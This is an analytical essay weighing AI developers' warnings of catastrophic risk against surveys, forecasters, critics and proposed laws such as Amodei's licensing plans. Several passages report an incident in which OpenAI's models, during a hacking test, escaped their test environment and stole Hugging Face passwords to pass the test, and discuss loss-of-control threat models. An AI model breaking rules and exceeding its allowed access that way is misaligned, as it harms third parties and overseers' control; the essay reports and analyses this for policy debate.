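Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked a very different question. They surveyed 4,260 AI experts in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), and asked them "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of the 3,718 people who answered this question named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came up in 11% of answers and misinformation in 9%.

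Both sets of results could be accurate, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud that is happening this year. But people who vividly believed that AI had a 5% chance of killing them and their children would probably mention it. Many respondents may therefore not be firmly committed to their figure, or may think of the danger as remote. The UCL survey also predates the events that frightened people in 2026.

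### Who answers, and who doesn't

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view and that of Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation. She suspects that people who get a lot of email rarely reply, and that the answers therefore come from more junior researchers and people keen to be heard. AI Impacts has also received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

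Non-response on this scale could skew the results, but response rates would have to differ greatly between worried and calmer researchers for the concern to disappear. Half of the respondents in 2023 put the risk at 5% or more. Suppose that 22.5% of all researchers with that view answered the survey, but only 11.25% of the others did. The overall response rate would be the 15% that Grace and colleagues got, and a third of the whole field would still put the risk at 5% or more.

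To reduce this problem, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress and offered respondents $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure. But this result also counts against step 1, because if researchers who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer can't owe much to expertise.

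People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give far more extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event, asked nearly the same question before the discussion began, gave a median answer of about 50%. Two years of AI progress and small changes in the question may explain part of the gap, but an event about existential risk mostly attracts people who already think such a catastrophe is possible.

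### Specialists against practised forecasters

People who are good at forecasting in general might judge AI's dangers better than people who build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger helps to lead, compared the two in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting world events. They worked in teams and tried for months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

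The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas has suggested that experts magnify the importance of their own field. The tournament gives this some support. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the AI specialists' estimate of the danger from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists might overrate the danger they study, understand it better, or have chosen their subject because it frightened them. If most specialists are more pessimistic than generalists about their own subject, the AI specialists' pessimism is less remarkable than it looks.

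By 2025 the institute could score the short-term forecasts. Across all subjects, the specialists and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate, but both had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the specialists had on average given about a 25% chance to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

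Those scores weaken the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, to the extent that it was based on an expectation of slow progress. They don't confirm the specialists' 3% estimate. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

The experts in the later surveys were also too cautious about progress. In 2023, researchers told Grace and colleagues that AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.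 The proof was consistent with the panel's forecast, but it came within about a year, much sooner than the forecast suggested.

Murphy and colleagues noted that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. On mathematics, at least, the leaders' expectations have held up better than the panel's. Legislators who want to know what AI will be able to do in a year or two should therefore give AI developers' forecasts more weight than those of a typical outside expert.

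### Who joins an AI company

A scientist who thought in 2016 that AI would stay weak for a century had little reason to join OpenAI. Amodei feared superintelligence before he worked in the industry, so that fear didn't come from building frontier models. When someone who held such views before joining later reports that AI is powerful and frightening, building it may have added little to what they already believed.

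*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI progress. That would bias the results towards expectations of powerful AI, but not necessarily towards fear of it. Field asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The group of safety researchers was tiny, so these figures are only suggestive. But they fit the fact that many of the most quoted insiders, such as Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Geoffrey Irving, have worked on safety. Companies hire people to work on catastrophic risks, and those who apply are usually already worried about them.

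The press then quotes the AI developers whose warnings are most alarming. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Hubinger's and Irving's estimates and adds one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if governments neither regulated AI nor coordinated a slowdown. Employees who put the risk at one in a thousand seldom say so publicly, and few newspapers would report it if they did.

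Colleagues also learn from each other, so their agreement adds less than independent agreement would. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which published the results, reported a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A reader complained in a comment of an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, told them to read memos by central figures in the movement, and then asked for their opinions.

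*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. Their answers are an extreme case of opinions that are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text.

People who changed their minds are better witnesses. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was decades away, and says that the language models of the early 2020s persuaded him otherwise. Paul Christiano is a weaker example. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes his view that there is now a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But Christiano has worked on this danger for most of his career, and recent events seem to have changed his view of when it might come more than his view of whether it exists.

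### Researchers with nothing to sell

As Alexander pointed out, many experts with no company to promote share the fear. Bengio, for example, has spent his career mainly in universities. Two surveys with opposite styles of question also support Alexander, since neither found any sign that a company salary makes people more afraid. AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023 and found a median estimate of at least 5% for existential risk in both groups. Karanam found that about 3% of people in each group named existential risk as their greatest worry.

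This is good evidence against the theory that companies manufacture the fear, but it doesn't support the claim that builders are the best judges of AI's dangers. If working inside a company revealed a grave danger, industry researchers should be more worried than academics. The surveys can't rule out that a few hundred people with access to the strongest unreleased models know something others don't, because "industry" includes thousands who have never used such a model. Marks's remark that senior employees are the most concerned suggests a way to test this. An outside group could anonymously survey staff at the leading companies and compare people in similar jobs who have and haven't worked with those models.

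### What the sceptics now argue

LeCun has left Meta and runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. He has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working understanding of the physical world and can't plan well. He also argues that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build safe goals into machines as they go, much as they made jet engines reliable. He stands to gain if investors come to see language models as a dead end, so his reassurances deserve the same suspicion as other executives' warnings.

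The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to believe that language models are close to their limits, though they provide little evidence about physical skills. LeCun's point about motives doesn't depend on those limits, and the Hugging Face break-in is more relevant to it. OpenAI's models showed no apparent desire to dominate anyone and were only trying to pass a test. A capable system can do damage while pursuing an ordinary goal if its makers haven't managed to build in the right safeguards.

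Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who compare AI to electricity and the internet, have a stronger case because their argument allows for rapid technical progress. They distinguish what AI can do from how much power people give it. Companies have to turn a new ability into products, customers have to reorganise their work around those products, and in risky fields such as medicine both steps take years. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not count against their view, because the proof would not change who controls a power station.

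In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid, but nobody has either past cases or a tested theory for extinction through AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and writing them as percentages makes them look more precise than they are. This criticism applies equally to LeCun's estimate of nearly zero and Irving's estimate of 50%.

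In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree more about whether anyone will build such a system soon, and how fast it would spread, than about whether it would be dangerous. Developers have useful inside knowledge about when they might build it, but they know much less about how hospitals, armies and electricity grids would adopt it.

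### Whether a good record carries over

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks past predictions should settle whom to trust. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he compares reasonable-sounding sceptics who have been wrong for a decade with alarming experts who have been right. His example of a sceptic is the technology writer Ed Zitron, who in 2024 called generative AI a dead end that had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and judged all but one wrong. Bregman's example of an alarmed expert is Kokotajlo, who had no job in the industry in 2021 when he wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Kokotajlo predicted that AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

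Bregman also writes that the world is running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's own team made that estimate, but he supports it with METR's finding that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's work on its models.

Bregman is right that Kokotajlo has earned a hearing. But comparing him with Zitron makes the debate look more one-sided than it is, because Zitron predicted that AI would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that, nor did the many academics who expected progress but doubted extinction. It is also easy to pick out the best forecaster afterwards. If hundreds of people had published scenarios in 2021, a few would have done well partly by luck.

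A bigger difficulty is that Bregman's evidence is about what AI can do, as he acknowledges when he says the alarmed experts have been right about capabilities. Suppose that in 2016 someone assigned probabilities to three possible futures. The table, which uses invented numbers, gives the probability that each future would have produced the progress seen since then, and the probability the person should assign to each future now.

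| Future | Belief in 2016 | Chance of the progress since seen | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| AI improves fast and people stay in control | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| AI improves fast and causes a catastrophe | 10% | 80% | 18% |

Fast progress should make this person more afraid, since the chance of catastrophe has risen from 10% to 18%. But the safe fast future is still three times as likely as the catastrophic one, as it was in 2016, because the same progress was expected in both. Even complete certainty that AI will keep improving fast would raise the chance of catastrophe only to 25%. To justify a higher estimate, the person would need evidence that is more likely in the catastrophic fast future than in the safe one.

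Hinton's record shows that someone can predict what AI will be able to do and still misjudge its effects. In 2016 Hinton, who had never worked in radiology, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He was roughly right about the technology, which became very good at reading scans. But hospitals still train and employ radiologists, whose work involves much more than that.

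Predictions about how AI misbehaves would be a fairer test of the people who warn of catastrophe. Theorists of instrumental convergence expected long ago that capable systems would break rules to reach ordinary goals, and OpenAI's models did so in July. That result is stronger evidence for the warnings than Kokotajlo's successful predictions about chatbots, because it would have been less likely if AI were going to stay easy to control. But it is only one episode, and the damage was small.

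The warnings would be easier to judge if more of them came with dates. Amodei has forecast that AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027. If nothing like that is possible by then, people should trust his next forecast less. But the word "could" will make it hard to prove him wrong, so he should say now what result would change his mind.

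## Whether the warnings draw attention to the wrong dangers

Some critics agree with the developers that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, but think the developers are warning about the wrong dangers. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are happening now, and that it makes AI companies look like humanity's guardians when their own power is part of the danger. They also fear that describing AI as overwhelmingly powerful encourages governments and rival companies to build it faster. These criticisms could hold even if superintelligence might kill everyone, because a law written for that danger may do little for the people AI is hurting today.

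### Harms that are already here

The open letter that Musk signed in March 2023, published by the Future of Life Institute, asked developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the letter within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that AI companies were already causing. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

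The journal Nature took up the argument that June in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price wrote a reply, and his *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that serious discussion of actual risks is.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the same complaint in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace. She told the Associated Press (AP) that people were "once again" discussing existential risk and neglecting dangers that already exist. Her example was military technology, where AI systems are "already used to kill people". The AP report also mentions other subjects the companies might prefer to avoid, including mass surveillance, the environmental impact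 of data centres, and uncontrolled hacking incidents.

Hacking doesn't fit the complaint well, because Amodei's call for a slowdown drew more attention to the Hugging Face break-in. Shoker's own example, an AI system that helps an army kill its intended targets, fits much better. Such a system hasn't escaped anyone's control, so a warning about losing control doesn't cover it.

### What five headlines do to a reader

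If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

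Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The third experiment repeated measures from the first two.

| What participants rated | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
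| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines affected nobody, three or four of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers also report figures corrected for the number of tests. Both results in the top row and the +0.18 remain significant after the correction. Reading about extinction therefore made people more worried about extinction and, in the first experiment, slightly more worried about present harms.

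Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction. It narrowly misses significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

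But the participants in these experiments didn't have to choose between worries. A reader can start to fear extinction without worrying less about losing a job, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. The control group also read nothing about AI. If extinction stories do harm by replacing stories about biased algorithms, the more relevant comparison is with people who read about biased algorithms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

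### Newspaper space and legislators' time

Existential risks take up a small part of the news about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles reporting negative effects of AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms and violations of rights, such as invasions of privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, and 1.9% covered environmental harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the articles and made a fair number of mistakes, but probably not so many that most of the articles were really about existential risks.

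Attention to AI's dangers has also grown overall. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. Stories about extinction can therefore increase without reducing the number about discrimination. The same study found more mentions of "AI risks" that didn't explain which risks, and such vague mentions don't help people who warn about either danger.

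American government documents show a similar pattern. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify 684 federal documents on AI, including bills that never passed, and counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
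| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 | 1 |

Officials gave a good deal of attention to catastrophic misuse, but the fear behind most of the 2026 warnings, that AI will act against its makers, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination.

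State legislatures gave extinction even less attention. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counts 109 state laws on AI enacted by 1 July. Fourteen regulate companion chatbots, and at least six limit how health insurers use AI. California and New York had passed laws on the safety of frontier models in 2025, and only Illinois was about to add another.

Brennen also reports that broad laws against algorithmic discrimination suffered a "near total collapse" in 2026, and that Colorado greatly narrowed the one it had passed two years earlier. This looks more like what Gebru and colleagues feared, but fear of extinction is unlikely to have caused it. Brennen thinks federal pressure helped shape what the states passed, since President Trump had ordered lawsuits against state AI laws that were too burdensome. Trump calls talk of risks to humanity a hoax, so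 fear of extinction probably didn't distract him from discrimination.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about California in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported, though one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

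These counts are better evidence of what institutions do than the experiments are, but they can't show what newspapers and legislators would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. A count of laws is also a poor measure of how legislators spend their time, because one fiercely disputed frontier bill may take more hearings than ten uncontroversial ones. All the counts end before September 2026, when Coxon resigned. Shoker's complaint was about that month, and nobody has yet published a comparable count for it.

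### One letter, many fears

People who signed the pause letter often did so for reasons not given in it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. They found that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway, and another signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

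Their fears varied widely. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning, worried most about countries turning AI into weapons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about badly paid content moderators who get no psychological support. Others named fraud, job losses or people's attachment to chatbots. James Koppel did fear human extinction, and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

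The sample is small, excludes everyone who refused to sign, and consists mostly of academics rather than AI developers. Still, the interviews show that it would be misleading to cite the letter's 50,000 signatures as evidence that 50,000 people believed AI might kill everyone. The same caution applies to the July 2026 letter on pacing. Its text is more specific, but an employee could have signed it out of fear of cyberattacks or mass unemployment, and nobody has published interviews with its signatories.

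The interviewees did agree that companies should slow down and that AI was too important to leave entirely to the free market. Their signatures on the letter are therefore better evidence that experts wanted regulation than that they feared extinction.

The interviews also complicate the argument that the letter distracted from present harms. Winfield and Vardi cared about the kinds of harm that Gebru and colleagues accused the letter of ignoring, and they signed a letter about out-of-control machines to draw attention to those harms. But journalists mostly quoted famous signatories such as Musk, and the public heard little about content moderators. Signing may therefore have drawn less attention to present harms than they hoped.

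### The danger of an obedient AI

AI companies could become dangerous even if their technology never disobeyed them. If a company built a fully aligned superintelligence, one that did exactly what its owner wanted, the danger that most developer warnings describe would be gone. But the company would control a system that could outthink every government, court and competitor. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a few companies were already close to being more powerful than the largest nation states.

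Warnings about runaway AI can hide this problem, because they present the company as the guard and the machine as the threat. Gebru and colleagues object to this framing and argue that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". For example, people usually say of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's models escaped and stole passwords. It is equally true that OpenAI gave its models a hacking test in a test environment with a security flaw. The usual description leads people to ask how to control AI, while the other would lead them to ask what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

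The Nature editorial also raised concerns about who gets to speak. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, the institute's director, Amba Kak, says that tech leaders' letters are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". A debate about superintelligence favours people who build frontier models, while one about automated welfare decisions would favour claimants, lawyers and social workers.

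Critics concerned mainly with the power of AI companies tend to want different laws from those the companies propose. When Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023, Dana McKay, a technology researcher in Melbourne, replied that "a handful of privileged people" controlled AI. In RMIT University's *AI industry leaders call for more regulation*, she proposes a special tax on AI companies and suggests considering criminal liability for their directors, neither of which was in Altman's testimony.

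This objection is stronger against the executives than against their staff. Coxon objected to companies deciding such matters on their own. The title of Altman and Brockman's memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, does not specify which people. Federal officials have barely considered who should have control either, since only one of the 684 documents Hung and colleagues counted contains detailed measures against the concentration of power.

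### Fear as a reason to build

OpenAI is a very good example to support the charge that frightening talk speeds up AI. Musk and Altman already feared AI when they founded the company in 2015. Musk has since said that he wanted a counterweight to Google because its co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about twenty years, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but as a co-founder he was in a position to know what led to OpenAI.

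OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then made its rivals hurry. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Google declared a "code red" and set up a fast-track review for new AI products, while Microsoft's chief executive announced that "a race starts today". By then Musk was trying to slow AI development. He had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and in 2021 his foundation was the largest listed donor to the institute behind the pause letter.

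Nobody can say how much later today's models would have arrived without OpenAI. The delay might have been only a few years, since Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Still, people who feared AI founded a company that sped up its development, much as Szilard's fear of a German bomb helped start the American bomb project.

OpenAI's founding is a weaker guide to the effect of warnings in 2026. Hardly anyone in 2015 expected powerful AI soon, so people who took the danger seriously were also among the few who saw the opportunity. Governments and investors no longer need warnings to learn that AI is powerful, because they can use it. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does.

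Whether a warning encourages racing probably depends on which part of it people believe. A government that believes AI will be immensely powerful has a reason to build it before its rivals do. If it also believes nobody could control the AI, it has much less reason, because it would gain nothing by building it first. The Trump administration seems to have accepted that AI will be powerful but dismissed the danger. OpenAI's founders accepted both, but trusted themselves to be more careful than Google. Developers who want a slowdown should therefore avoid suggesting that AI would be safe in the right hands, which is hard for executives who are building it themselves.

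### Rules that serve both

Price thinks the quarrel over whether to focus on present or future dangers is unnecessary, because good regulation has to deal with both. He also cites a principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. This is a good reply to Nature's call to stop discussing extinction. But it shows only that extinction deserves some attention, not how much, and Price accepts that time and money are limited.

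*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may also make a future catastrophe harder to handle. For example, a public that no longer knows which news to believe would respond badly to any emergency.

Mandatory incident reporting is the clearest example of a rule that could help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Regulators who learn about every serious failure can compensate today's victims and spot patterns before they lead to a disaster. Gebru and colleagues also asked for transparency, including disclosure of training data and model designs, and inspectors looking for catastrophic risks would want some of the same information. They agreed with parts of the pause letter, such as its call for watermarks on synthetic media.

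But a reporting rule serves both purposes only if it defines an incident broadly enough. A law that covers only catastrophes won't help someone a biased program has rejected for a job. Even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's SB 53.

Other rules serve one purpose and do little for the other. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. A rule that applies only to the largest models does not cover a small program that wrongly stops somebody's benefits. Legislators with time for only one bill will sometimes have to choose between the two purposes.

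Campaigners who care mainly about extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They were writing before Coxon resigned. The size of his audience shows that warnings about extinction can get the public's attention, but it is too early to tell whether they can keep it.

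## From believing the warning to choosing a law

Legislators who believe everything the developers say about AI's dangers still have to decide which law to pass. Step 6 of the argument, which goes from the danger to state restraint, depends on how much of the danger a particular law would remove and what drawbacks it would have, and fear of AI is not evidence about either.

### What a rule is worth

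A rule is worth having if its benefit exceeds its cost, and a simple formula gives the benefit:

benefit = chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of the risk that the rule removes

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, and a rule would remove a tenth of that risk. The expected benefit of the rule is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1, or 1 unit. If developers' warnings persuade legislators that the chance is 5%, the expected benefit rises to 5 units, and a rule that costs 3 units becomes worth adopting. But a rule that removes none of the risk has no benefit, however high the warnings raise legislators' estimate of the danger.

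The table applies the formula to four imaginary rules, with the same loss of 1,000 units.

| Rule | Share of risk removed | Cost | Benefit at 1% | Benefit at 5% | Worth having if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | 2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Licences for frontier models | 10% | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3% |
| Licences that miss the most dangerous models | 0% | 3 | 0 | 0 | Never |
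| A slowdown that hands the lead to careless rivals | −5% | 3 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Never |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at only 1% should still want the incident reports, which belong to the weak version of the argument. The slowdown in the last row does five times as much damage at 5% as at 1%. A counterproductive law does more harm if AI is more dangerous, so people who are very frightened have an extra reason to care about the law's details. When Shengjia Zhao signed the July letter, he similarly warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

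Legislators need to estimate what a law would do even if they consider extinction an infinite loss. Some people would object that an infinite loss justifies any rule that reduces the risk at all, whatever its other effects. But by the same reasoning, a rule that slightly increased the risk would be infinitely bad, and nobody can be sure in advance which kind a new law will be. Legislators have little evidence on which to base their estimate. Researchers have answered many survey questions about the chance of extinction, but a legislator also needs to know how much a licensing agency would reduce it.

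### Acting before the danger is proved

Waiting for proof is a poor policy when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. Publishing would bring benefits worth 60 units, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause a loss of 1,000. On average, publishing is worth 60 minus 50, or 10 units, so it looks like a good bet.

Suppose a year of tests would reveal whether the model was dangerous, and the delay would reduce the gain from a safe model by 5 units. If the company waits and publishes the model only if it is safe, it gains 55 units in 95% of cases and loses nothing in the rest, which averages about 52. Publishing at once was already worthwhile, but waiting is five times as good.

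All of this gain comes from the tests. If nobody learned anything during the year, the company would face the same gamble at the end of it, now worth 5 units instead of 10. The biologists' pause in 1974 was useful because they spent it working out which experiments needed which precautions. A law that slows AI down should specify what researchers are supposed to find out in the extra months and what result would end the slowdown.

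Early laws can also do little about the risks they are meant to reduce. In his June essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not ask for strict rules in 2023 and 2024. The company already thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or even threaten humanity, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have produced pointless paperwork and failed to address the worst dangers. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

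A premature rule can last a long time. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads and required a person to walk in front of each one. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the speed limit also applied to the first motor cars until 1896.

The broader a rule is, the more benefits it sacrifices. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in about 2017, warned that restricting AI as a whole would do great human and economic harm, because AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions. It favoured narrow limits, above all on weapons that choose their own targets. It dismissed controls aimed at superintelligence as premature, partly because machines "have no goals or motivations of their own". The incidents of 2026 make that reason much weaker,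 but broad restrictions would also do more harm now, since people rely on AI for far more.

Officials could also abuse a power to block models. Anthropic has been in court with the American government this year over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech by labelling it a supply-chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. A government that could also block Anthropic's models would have much more power over the company. Amodei would therefore let the state block models only for a short list of catastrophic risks, with protection against political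 favouritism.

### The same fear, different laws

Amodei's record shows that fear of AI does little to determine which law a person favors. He was worried in 2023 and asked for transparency. In June 2026 he wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. By November he wanted the state to control the pace of the whole industry. His fear grew over those years, but in June he said he wanted binding rules because the dangers had become definite enough to test for.

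Under the June plan, independent testers would check each large model for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Amodei thought that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need harsher measures.

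Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he proposed in November:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine every frontier model.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
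4. A much stronger new model would have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities grow across the industry.

The government could also block training and internal use, whereas the June plan dealt with release. This change is sensible because OpenAI's security incident last summer happened while the company was testing its models, so a rule about release would have applied too late.

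Amodei gives three reasons for stopping short of a pause. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that careful companies can build AI safely. Someone who shares his fear could reject all three. The first is a guess about what China would do, and the second depends on how the benefits compare with the risk. As for the third, Evan Hubinger, who works for Amodei, says nobody yet has a plan for building AI safely.

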